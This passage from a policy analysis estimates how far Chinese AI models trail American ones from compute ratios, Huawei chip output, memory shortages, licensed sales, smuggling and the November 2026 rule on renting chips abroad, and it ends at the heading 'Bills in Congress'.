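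The lag grows if the ratio grows. If American compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese compute fourfold, the ratio would rise by 25% a year and the lag would grow by about three weeks a year. CNAS argued in an earlier report that a country without access to better hardware falls further behind over time. The formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. A Chinese company that increased its spending as fast as its American rivals, but could never buy better chips, would fall behind by another 1.2 months each year.

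A long lead therefore requires a very large compute advantage. At current growth rates, a 12-month lead requires a 50-fold advantage and a 24-month lead requires a 2,500-fold advantage. At the older growth rates, the figures would be 12-fold and 144-fold. The 12-to-24-month American lead in Anthropic's 2028 scenario is hard to reach through chips unless progress slows or American companies also keep better methods to themselves.

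The lag also grows if progress slows on both sides while the ratio stays the same, because the follower then needs longer to cover the same gap in effective compute. If g fell from 5 to 2.5, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of 8.6 months instead of 7.

There are good reasons to expect slower growth in compute:

- **Chip production.** The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.
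- **Market share.** Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that such companies can outgrow the world total only while there is plenty of compute left for them to take over.
- **Training time.** Frontier developers have also scaled up by training for longer, which contributed about a third of the growth. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer ones stop making economic sense.

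Efficiency gains might then slow too. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute, rather than the number of researchers, as the main limit on finding better methods. If g fell to 2.5 and h fell to 5, the lag would be about 11 months. This assumes that both countries slow down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) considers a slowdown by American companies alone, which would shrink the ratio and could let the follower catch up.

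### Predicted and measured lags

The prediction depends on whose compute is compared. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts a leading American company's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. Comparisons of whole countries give higher ratios. Azhar and Petrovic (2026) put the ratio at eight in *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* ("Chinese AI may be repeating Toyota's upset of Detroit"), which describes an American group's visits to 14 Chinese developers.

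| Comparison | Ratio | Lag with g = 4, h = 3 | Lag with g = 5, h = 10 | Lag the same source reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading companies (Parrack) | 3.5 | 6 months | 4 months | A few months |
| Countries (Hoover Institution) | 7 | 9 months | 6 months | 6–9 months |
| Countries (Azhar and Petrovic) | 8 | 10 months | 6 months | 6–8 months |
| DeepSeek and American leaders | 20 | 14 months | 9 months | 12–18 months |

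The newer growth rates fit both comparisons of countries fairly well. The agreement may be partly luck, since companies rather than countries train models.

A tenfold compute ratio predicts a lag of 11 or 7 months, both longer than the four-month average that Epoch AI measured for open models in 2026. Part of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch measures the lag. Its average score gap was eight points, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, eight points take about seven months, which matches the lower prediction.

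The rest may come from counting all compute rather than only the compute that improves models. A leader with many customers uses some of its chips to serve them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. If the follower spends a larger share on research than the leader, the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in total chips. But Azhar and Petrovic report that more than half of China's compute goes to inference, so the gap in research compute may instead be the wider one.

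Followers also know what works, so they can skip many of the failed experiments that came before a successful method. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their compute on experiments. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Copying still takes compute, since MiniMax and Zhipu use much more on experiments than on final training runs. Even a company that understood a new method on the day it appeared might need three months to train a model with it. The formula leaves out this delay, because it gives a lag of zero when both sides have equal compute.

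Finally, as Heim argued, a follower can concentrate its compute on one model. If the leader used a tenth of its chips for its best model and the follower used a third, a tenfold advantage in chips would shrink to threefold in training, and the predicted lag would fall to just over three months. The gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 was wider. For the speculative elevenfold difference in their training compute, the formula gives a lag of 7.4 months. The actual lag was about seven months, counting five and a half months between the release dates and a month and a half of normal progress to account for Kimi K2.5's slightly lower score.

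### Whether both sides use compute equally well

The formula assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful to both sides. If the follower gets twice as much from each unit as the leader does, the effective ratio is half the compute ratio, and if it gets half as much, the effective ratio is double the compute ratio.

DeepSeek's R1 suggests that Chinese companies can sometimes get more from each unit of compute than their American rivals. Epoch estimates that o1 used about ten times as much training compute as R1, though its figure for o1 is again speculative. Yet R1 followed o1-preview by only about four months. To follow that closely at current growth rates, DeepSeek would have had to get about two and a half times as much from each unit of compute as OpenAI did. Kimi K2.5's lag can be explained with almost no such advantage.

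Azhar and Petrovic claim a larger efficiency advantage for Chinese companies. They put China's training compute about two years behind America's and argue that its models should trail by more than two years. Because the models trail by only six to eight months, they conclude that Chinese companies get four to seven times more capability from their compute than conventional scaling laws predict. But a two-year lag in compute would mean a two-year lag in capability only if methods had not improved. With g = 5 and h = 10, it means a lag of about ten months. To account for the remaining two to four months, Chinese companies would have to be roughly two to three and a half times as efficient as American ones.

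Some of that may come from training on American models rather than from their own ingenuity. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, reports that US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of narrowing the gap this way, though analysts saw other causes as well. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho tentatively estimates that the practice can make compute go several times further, but less than ten times. With a tenfold compute disadvantage, a threefold gain would shorten the lag from seven months to less than four.

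Liang's 2024 estimate, by contrast, implies a longer lag. If Chinese companies needed four times as much compute for the same result, a tenfold compute advantage would have the effect of a fortyfold one, and the lag would be about 11 months. DeepSeek may have improved since then, or Liang may have been too pessimistic.

The estimates of h are also less certain if companies differ in efficiency. Ho acknowledges that an earlier paper of his assumed, as the formula does for simplicity, that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic, says this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

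### When compute speeds up research

So far, both sides have had the same methods at the same time. Anthropic's argument that the leader will find better methods first depends on how much faster research goes with extra compute.

Parrack estimates that a company with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. That is close to a square-root rule, under which a company needs four times the compute to double its speed. By that rule, Parrack's figure of a ninefold advantage between the two countries would make research only about three times as fast.

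Research speeds up by less than the compute advantage because it is hard to do in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with manufacturing. A factory with twice the workers and machines can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same things twice. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work discovers almost nothing new. Managers have to divide the problem and combine the results, and some experiments can't start until others have finished.

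Even so, a speed advantage of 1.9 could matter a lot if methods didn't spread. Suppose the leader improves its efficiency tenfold a year, while the follower works 1.9 times more slowly and learns nothing from the leader. The follower would improve only 3.4-fold, and with the compute ratio fixed at 3.5, the lag would grow from just under four months to more than seven within a year. The average lag Epoch measured rose by only one month between October 2025 and May 2026. Either Chinese companies copy most of what American ones discover, or extra compute doesn't yet speed up research as much as Parrack estimates.

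A compute advantage could produce a larger lead as AI does more of the research. A company with more compute can run more experiments, but it still has to hire people to design them. Once AI systems can design experiments, the same compute can also run AI researchers, and a company with better models will have better researchers. Ho thought in April 2026 that this effect was noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to become much larger within a few years. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives one early sign. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on 8% in the second quarter of 2026.

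Faster research could also make a lead look smaller when measured in months. If efficiency improved a hundredfold a year on both sides, a tenfold compute advantage would amount to a lead of only 4.4 months, but each of those months would bring much more progress than a month does now.

An American company could also give up its speed advantage deliberately. Parrack argues that the United States could use some of its extra compute for safety and security and still keep pace with China. Larsen and Dean give an illustration in which a company cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 64% to 19%. Parrack estimates that this would slow the company's research by a factor of almost 1.9, enough to cancel nearly all of its advantage over a Chinese rival with 3.5 times less research compute. If the company instead kept twice as much research compute as the rival, it would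 still work about 1.4 times as fast.

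## Chip totals on each side and China's own production

In a December 2026 study for the think tank IFP, Pilz and Khan project that the five largest American AI developers will average 1.37 million B300-equivalents of compute at the end of 2026, and the five largest Chinese developers 130,000. The ratio is about ten to one, with an 80% interval from six to eighteen. At the newer growth rates, the lag formula predicts a lag of five and a half to nine months across this interval. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between leading companies, which gave a predicted lag of only four months, is well below the six-to-eighteen interval.

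The averages don't show how widely companies differ. Liang said in May that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. If he was right, it had about 8,000 B300-equivalents, or a sixteenth of the Chinese average.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the compute a company uses can also differ a lot from what it owns, because some developers mainly rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google has the equivalent of about five million H100s, or two million B300s, but rents part of that to other companies.

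### Why the ratios differ

For the two countries as a whole, Pilz and Khan put the US-to-China ratio at 11 to 1 when they count chips by location and 8.1 to 1 when they count them by user. The second ratio is lower because Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad. If the American total is about the same in both counts, rented chips make up about a quarter of the compute that Chinese companies use, close to the 30% an analyst estimated before the November 2026 rule. Losing all the rented chips would raise the ratio from 8.1 to 11, which would add only about a month to the predicted lag.

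Older data give a similar ratio between the two countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. That was about a third of the country's compute, so China had roughly two million. Google's five million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world's compute, so the five big American owners have about 14 million, or seven times China's total. Dan Wang's ratio for November 2026 is also seven.

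These ratios compare processing speed, which matters most for training. Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip moves data between its memory and processors. By that measure, the five largest American developers lead the five largest Chinese ones by only 6.2 to 1. The Nvidia chips made or approved for China are relatively strong in bandwidth. An H200, for example, has about 40% of a B300's processing speed but 60% of its bandwidth. Chinese companies are therefore at less of a disadvantage in serving models than in training them.

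The ratio also depends on numerical precision. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less accurate, while Nvidia's older Hopper chips and Huawei's Ascend 910C can't. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that if no American chips reached China, American companies would get 21 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as Chinese companies at 8-bit precision, and 49 times as much at 4-bit. Most training did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic when IFP wrote, but a switch to it would widen the gap even if neither side got more chips.

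### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei's main AI chips in 2026 are the Ascend 910C and the newer Ascend 950. The table's specifications for the B300 and the 910C come from Blablová and Rahman, and those for the H200 are calculated from the advantage over the 910C that IFP reports. The bandwidths of the two newest Ascends come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian report on Huawei's plans.

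| Chip | Processing speed, 16-bit (trillion operations a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 990 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950 | Probably below the 910C | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027 | About twice the 950 | 9.6 |

The Ascend 950 has less total processing power than the chip it replaces. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the source of the CFR estimates of Huawei's output, that this could mean SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and McGuire suspects that most or all of the earlier Ascends used them. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) notes that, as of October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found a TSMC processor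 and Korean memory.

Huawei's chips also perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. On paper, the 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's processing speed, but in DeepSeek's tests it delivered about 60% of the H100's performance.

Huawei's next chip should be a bigger improvement. In December 2025 McGuire expected Huawei to have no chip better than the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved the release of the Ascend 960's training version, the 960DT, forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Huawei claims the Ascend 960 is roughly twice as powerful as its predecessor, according to the Russian trade magazine Открытые системы (*В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов*, 2026). The 960DT would have as much memory as a B300 and more bandwidth.

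The 960 would still be well behind in processing power. McGuire puts the best American chips at about five times the 910C's power in late 2025 and expects Nvidia to be 17 times ahead by the second half of 2027. The 960 would have twice the power of the 950, which is weaker than the 910C, so it would have less than two-fifths the power of a B300. It would cut Nvidia's expected late-2027 lead from 17 times to eight times at best.

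### Processors and memory

A factory prints many copies of a processor on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts them apart. The share that work is called the yield. A single flaw can ruin a processor, and a large AI processor is more likely to contain one than a small phone processor. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yields at its 7-nanometre process below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. IFP cites estimates between 5% and 20% for Ascend chips, compared with perhaps 60–80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. IFP combines yields with the number and quality of wafers to calculate that the United States and its partners could make more than 170 times as many advanced processors as China in 2025.

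The research firm SemiAnalysis is much more optimistic about processors. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to get millions of Ascend processors. SMIC had been giving most of its capacity to phone chips, which are smaller and more profitable, but it could switch to Ascend processors. Huawei was also building its own factories.

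Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips, and a 910C takes about eight stacks. Chinese companies had bought 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung delivered seven million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of the American controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025.

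After that, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They thought Huawei could make more than five million chips if it had unlimited memory. SemiAnalysis therefore has both the highest estimate of Huawei's potential output and the lowest forecast of its actual output.

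### Forecasts of Huawei's output

The table converts the forecasts for 2026 into B300-equivalents at IFP's rate of five 910Cs to one B300. IFP also cites a Bloomberg forecast.

| Estimate for 2026 | Ascend chips | B300-equivalents | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | About 60,000 | Foreign memory runs out |
| Bloomberg | About 800,000 | 160,000 | Output keeps growing |
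| McGuire, median case | 1 million | Under 200,000 | Growth from the high end of most public estimates |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | Under 400,000 | Twice the median |
| Patel and colleagues, potential | Over 5 million | Over 1 million | Every processor gets memory |

IFP expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026. Even if Huawei had all the memory it needed, it would make only about a seventh as many.

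CFR's figures of 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027 come from McGuire's aggressive case. In his median case, Huawei's output is under 3% of Nvidia's and falls to 1% by 2027. The aggressive case assumes 800,000 chips in 2025, which McGuire describes as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had already put that year's shipments at 805,000. The two sources disagree mainly about 2026. McGuire projects that Huawei's output will more than double in both cases, while SemiAnalysis projects that it will fall by more than 60% because of a memory shortage.

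Evidence from late 2026 supports the view that memory is a problem. In September, the Russian technology site CNews reported that Chinese manufacturers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50%, and named the rising cost of foreign memory as an obstacle to Chinese alternatives to Nvidia (*Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца*, 2026). Huawei admitted the same month that it couldn't meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

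But the price rises suggest that Chinese chipmakers were still getting memory from abroad, which SemiAnalysis had assumed they mostly wouldn't. Liang's remarks about Huawei's allocations also suggest higher output. If DeepSeek was getting 16,000 Ascend 950s and three big internet companies were getting ten times as many each, Huawei had promised about half a million chips to four customers. This is rough evidence from a leaked transcript, and Huawei may not have delivered all the chips in 2026. The evidence still makes Bloomberg's forecast more plausible than the lowest one, though even Bloomberg's figure is only about 2% of American output.

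China's other chip designers together make half as much as Huawei, according to an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that IFP cites. Including them would make China's total noticeably larger, but still a few per cent of America's.

### Clusters, electricity and state coordination

Huawei links many chips into clusters to make up for their individual weakness. One cluster, the CloudMatrix 384, links 384 Ascend 910Cs and can outperform a standard Nvidia system, which links at most 72 Blackwells. IFP considers that comparison misleading because anyone can connect several Nvidia systems in the same way. The important measures are how much computing power a company gets for its money and how many chips it can buy. IFP estimates that even the weakened Blackwell chip Nvidia planned for China would offer 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as a 910C.

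In September 2026 Huawei presented a design for a cluster of a million processors. The Bloomberg forecast is equivalent to about 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, so one such cluster could take more than a year of Huawei's output. Better connections between chips help a developer use the chips it has, especially in training runs spread over thousands of them, but don't make up for a shortage of chips.

Cheap electricity has a similar limit. The CloudMatrix delivers 2.5 times less performance per watt than the best Blackwell systems, so a Chinese data centre using it needs about 2.5 gigawatts to match a one-gigawatt American one. China has enough spare generating capacity to make this affordable, so power is unlikely to stop Huawei's customers from using its chips. But cheap electricity would narrow the compute gap only if American companies ran out of power for the chips they had bought.

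State coordination could do more to shorten the lag. If Beijing pooled the compute of the five largest Chinese developers, one project would have 650,000 B300-equivalents, nearly half as much as the average large American developer. The lag formula would then predict a lag of just over two months instead of seven. But the companies would have no compute left to serve their customers or run their own research, and those renting chips abroad couldn't easily hand them over.

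Beijing has so far coordinated chipmaking more than model training. Chan told Congress that China is aggressively trying to become self-sufficient in semiconductors. A state fund has invested $2 billion in CXMT, and IFP expects the government to guarantee demand for Chinese chips by restricting American ones. The government could also push SMIC to make fewer phone processors and more Ascends. As Patel and colleagues point out, Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi can still buy phone processors from TSMC. This shift in SMIC's production would relieve a shortage of AI processors, but not the shortage of memory.

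### Training on Huawei chips

Developers can train language models on Huawei's hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFlytek's Spark 3.5 in January 2024, and a reasoning model, Spark X1, followed a year later. Neither shows that Huawei's hardware can train a frontier model. Blablová and Rahman found that the training runs Huawei had published for its own models by July 2025 used only several thousand chips each, compared with hundreds of thousands for frontier training.

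According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek couldn't get acceptable performance from Huawei's chips in 2025, and using them delayed its next model. Software was a large part of the problem for Chinese developers in general. Nvidia has been refining CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, since 2007. Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019, and developers complained of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* notes that developers have to rewrite and optimise their code to switch. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help.

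The best evidence of improvement is Triolo's report that Z.ai trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei hardware. GLM-5.2 was close to the frontier when it came out in June 2026, three to six months behind closed models on general tests. It is less clear whether Z.ai did all of the training on Huawei's chips, how many it used, or how much longer the training took. Other leading Chinese developers were still training their flagship models on Nvidia's chips that summer.

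There could be more such training than outsiders know about. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a study of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's site in May 2026, reports that few developers disclose which hardware they used. A Chinese company may also have reasons to exaggerate its use of domestic chips, which Beijing encourages, or to say nothing about Nvidia chips it shouldn't have. The evidence so far shows that Huawei's chips can train a good model, but not that a company relying on them can keep up.

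### Whether the ratio will rise by 2028

If American companies keep adding compute at more than ten times the Chinese rate, a ten-to-one lead in total compute will widen. Three scenarios show how much depends on foreign chips and memory. Each starts with a tenfold American advantage at the end of 2026 and assumes that American compute grows 3.3-fold a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total has grown at that rate since 2022. The ratio of new American chips to new Chinese chips stays at the level that IFP's figures imply for 2026, except where the memory shortage ends.

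- **China relies on its own chips.** American companies add 31 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and the overall ratio rises to about 26 by the end of 2028.
- **Smuggling continues.** If smugglers get 4% of the chips that American companies planned to make, the United States adds just under 12 times as much as China. The ratio rises only slightly, to between 11 and 12.
- **The memory shortage ends.** Suppose Huawei makes the equivalent of five million 910Cs in 2027, or one million B300-equivalents, and other Chinese designers make half as much again. American companies would by then be adding about 17 million B300-equivalents a year, or 11 times as much. If both sides' output grew equally fast in 2028, the ratio would rise only slightly, to about 11, even without foreign chips.

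The first two scenarios may overestimate China's position, because McGuire expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia in 2027. They may also underestimate it, since Chinese memory production could grow quickly from a very low base. Patel and colleagues think CXMT could make tens of millions of memory stacks a year with less than half of its wafer capacity, once it converts its ordinary memory lines. CXMT still lacked the equipment for that in September 2025.

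American policy could matter more than either. McGuire calculated that buying three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own chip production could in any year until 2028 or 2029. Large licensed sales could therefore keep the ratio down even if Huawei produced fewer chips than expected.

Nvidia no longer ships H200s to China and Huawei is still short of supply, so the ratio is more likely to rise than fall by 2028. It would probably fall only if the United States allowed large sales again, because even an early end to the memory shortage would do little more than keep it near its current level. But even a big rise would lengthen the lag only modestly. By the formula, going from 10 to 26 adds about three months.

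## Licensed sales, smuggling and rented chips abroad

Chinese developers buy American AI chips under US licences, buy smuggled ones, or rent them in data centres outside China. Access through licensed sales and rentals narrowed in the same week of November 2026, when Nvidia stopped shipping H200-class chips to China and the rule on rented chips took effect. Smuggling, which was already illegal, has probably brought in far more compute than the H200 sales did.

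| Route | Estimated size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales | $2.4 billion of H200-class chips in one quarter, or about 32,000 B300-equivalents | Legal with a licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Smuggling | 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, or about 264,000 B300-equivalents | Illegal |
| Renting abroad | About a quarter of the compute Chinese companies use | Suppliers need a licence above a threshold; existing sites have until February 2027 |

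The figure for licensed sales is rough because it assumes a price of $30,000 a chip. The figures for smuggling and renting come from Epoch AI's estimate and from Pilz and Khan's country ratios.

### Licensed sales

The H200 matters more for training than the H20 because it is much more powerful. In autumn 2025 the US administration considered allowing sales of the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. It turned the B30A down and then allowed the H200. IFP estimated that matching an American training cluster would cost a Chinese company about 20% more with B30As and about 50% more with H200s.

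IFP calculated how each policy would change the American advantage in AI compute made in 2026. The ranges for the H200 depend on how many chips Chinese companies buy.

| Policy for 2026 | US advantage in that year's new compute |
|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 21–49 times, depending on numerical precision |
| No sales, but smugglers get 4% of American chips | 11–12 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, 4-bit arithmetic in use | 2.1–6.7 times |
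| Unlimited H200 sales, 8-bit arithmetic | 1.3–4.0 times |
| B30A sales at Nvidia's share of business from China before the 2022 controls | 4 times |
| Sales of B30A-class chips by all American companies | China ahead by 1.1 times |

Sales reduce the ratio mainly by adding to China's total. IFP argues that the imported chips would replace few Chinese ones, because Huawei can't make enough to meet demand. Sales could also reduce the American total, since Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for the same memory, factory capacity and packaging.

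The January 2026 rule only partly loosened export controls. It covers chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000 (Federal Register, 2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800 and a B30A would score about 30,000, so the rule excludes the B30A. Sellers must also arrange third-party testing in the United States and check who their customers are and who could use the chips remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

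Actual sales were far below those in IFP's scenarios. If smugglers got 4% of American chips, as in the table, one quarter's sales of $2.4 billion would reduce the American advantage from about 11 times to a little over 10. Four such quarters would reduce it to just under 9. Reducing it to 4 would have required many times more sales.

Beijing is partly responsible for the low volumes. In autumn 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip. IFP suggested the regulators wanted either to push companies towards Chinese chips or to gain leverage for buying B30As. It expected any such ban to be short-lived or limited, because China couldn't meet its own demand. It also expected companies to want H200s in large numbers. The 2026 sales partly support that view. Chinese companies did buy H200s, but Beijing reportedly approved imports only selectively.

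Nvidia's halt closed this route without any change in the law, so it could reopen faster than the others. A forecast that assumes China will get no more H200s depends on what Nvidia and the US and Chinese governments decide.

### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling are hard to compare because they use different units. Epoch AI estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents, while Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s, well above Epoch AI's figure. The total in H100-equivalents would be higher still if many of the chips were Blackwells, which do more computation per watt. Chips that arrived in 2026 may account for some of the difference.

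IFP assumes, without counting chips, that smugglers get 4% of what American companies planned to make, which would be about 276,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. That is more than the 167,000 it expected all Chinese chip companies to make that year.

Smuggling a constant share of chips into China also limits how large the American advantage can become. IFP assumes that American companies keep three-quarters of the chips that don't go to China, with the rest going to customers in other countries. If 4% were smuggled and China made no chips of its own, American companies would still add only 18 times as much compute as Chinese ones (0.75 × 96 ÷ 4). The ratio could be far higher only if there were much less smuggling and Chinese production were weak.

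A single smuggling case can be large enough to matter to China's total chip supply. Fortune puts the scandal involving the American server maker Supermicro at $2.5 billion. If all that money bought servers that ended up in China, it would have paid for about 62,000 Hopper-class chips, at about $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server. That is roughly 25,000 B300-equivalents, or a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Some of the servers may never have reached China, so this is roughly an upper limit for Hopper-class chips.

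Enforcement has moved towards checking buyers before chips are exported. In May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply chips to any company whose parent is Chinese, wherever the company is. Quartz (2026) reports that the dispute was about whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia could obtain high-end processors. BIS said the requirement had existed since 2023, so the guidance did more to tighten compliance than to change the law.

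The November rule went further by requiring a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has American headquarters and the exporter files regular reports. The rule describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The US government can also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them or imposing new licence requirements.

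These checks make it harder for a new intermediary in Singapore or Malaysia to order thousands of chips and pass them on. They don't affect chips already in China, and an intermediary could set up in a sixth country. The threat of penalties is meant to discourage other governments from allowing that, but it works much more slowly than refusing a shipment.

### Why renting was legal

A Chinese company that couldn't import a Blackwell chip could usually still rent one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to 2009, when the export bureau concluded that its rules didn't cover selling computing capacity over a network. The bureau confirmed this in 2014. The controls applied to hardware, software and technology that crossed a border, and renting a chip abroad didn't involve exporting any of these.

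As late as May 2026, the bureau was telling data-centre operators in its guidance that they didn't have to stop existing operations if they otherwise followed the rules. The policy changed six months later, after a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. In its announcement of the new rule, BIS (2026) credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is very unusual for an export rule, and it makes the Treasury's views a useful guide to what comes next.

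### What the November rule requires

The rule restricts renting indirectly, by requiring a licence to supply or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. It covers any company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. So a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through its own subsidiary in Singapore.

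"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H200s, or about 200 B300s, which score roughly 60,000 each at 4-bit precision. The five largest Chinese developers use an average of 130,000 B300-equivalents each. Running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, 200 B300s would take about eleven months to perform the number of operations that Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5's training required. A site just below the threshold could serve customers or run small experiments, but it would be too slow to train a flagship model.

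Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid:

- The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network as a single system.
- It applies when an operator with other customers later switches its chips to Chinese ones, even if somebody else originally imported them.
- It follows American chips into foreign-made servers, however small a part of the server's value they are.

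Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that needs each new generation of Nvidia chips, but much less so for one that plans to run its current chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so a few operators may challenge them.

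### Gaps in the rule

The clearest exemption is for recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media show users. Chinese internet companies need a lot of compute for this, and the same chips can often train language models. To enforce the limit, the government has to know what a cluster is running as well as who is renting it.

The rule also depends on what the supplier knows about the final user. According to The Business Times, The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. Such an arrangement puts another company between the chips' owner and the Chinese developer. The rule formally covers it, but investigators first have to uncover the connection.

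Another gap specifically helps open models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) counts at least 16 companies outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon. Many of them use American chips, and the rule doesn't stop them because the company using the chips isn't Chinese. These companies supply inference compute that DeepSeek would otherwise have to provide itself, and some of the deployments also earn money for Chinese developers.

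The rule should therefore hurt the training of Chinese models more than their distribution abroad. It could also give a Chinese company a reason to publish its weights sooner, because foreign hosts can serve an open model as soon as they download it. If the company keeps the model closed, it has to find the chips to serve every customer itself.

### Moonshot's exposure

Moonshot is the most important test of the rule because it makes some of the strongest open models and relies on rented chips. Other leading Chinese developers trained their models that summer largely on Nvidia Blackwell chips abroad, so Moonshot probably trained Kimi K3 the same way.

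Moonshot has reportedly warned that losing all its overseas compute could double its six-month release interval. If the interval depended only on training time, a doubling would mean that Moonshot rents about half its compute abroad, which is twice the average for Chinese companies but plausible for a start-up. Some of the delay could also come from moving to other chips and rewriting software, and that part would be temporary.

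According to the lag formula, losing half its compute would eventually put Moonshot about two months further behind. Doubling the interval between major models would also make its newest one six months old on average instead of three. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and releases by other Chinese companies, would fill some of the gap.

Z.ai's next flagship model is already late, partly for reasons unrelated to chips. In November DeepSeek reportedly began cutting off long conversations and limiting daily use for non-paying users (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). These limits suggest a shortage of chips for inference. They are weaker evidence about the rule's effect, since DeepSeek builds its own clusters and existing overseas sites can keep serving Chinese customers until February.

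### Bills in Congress

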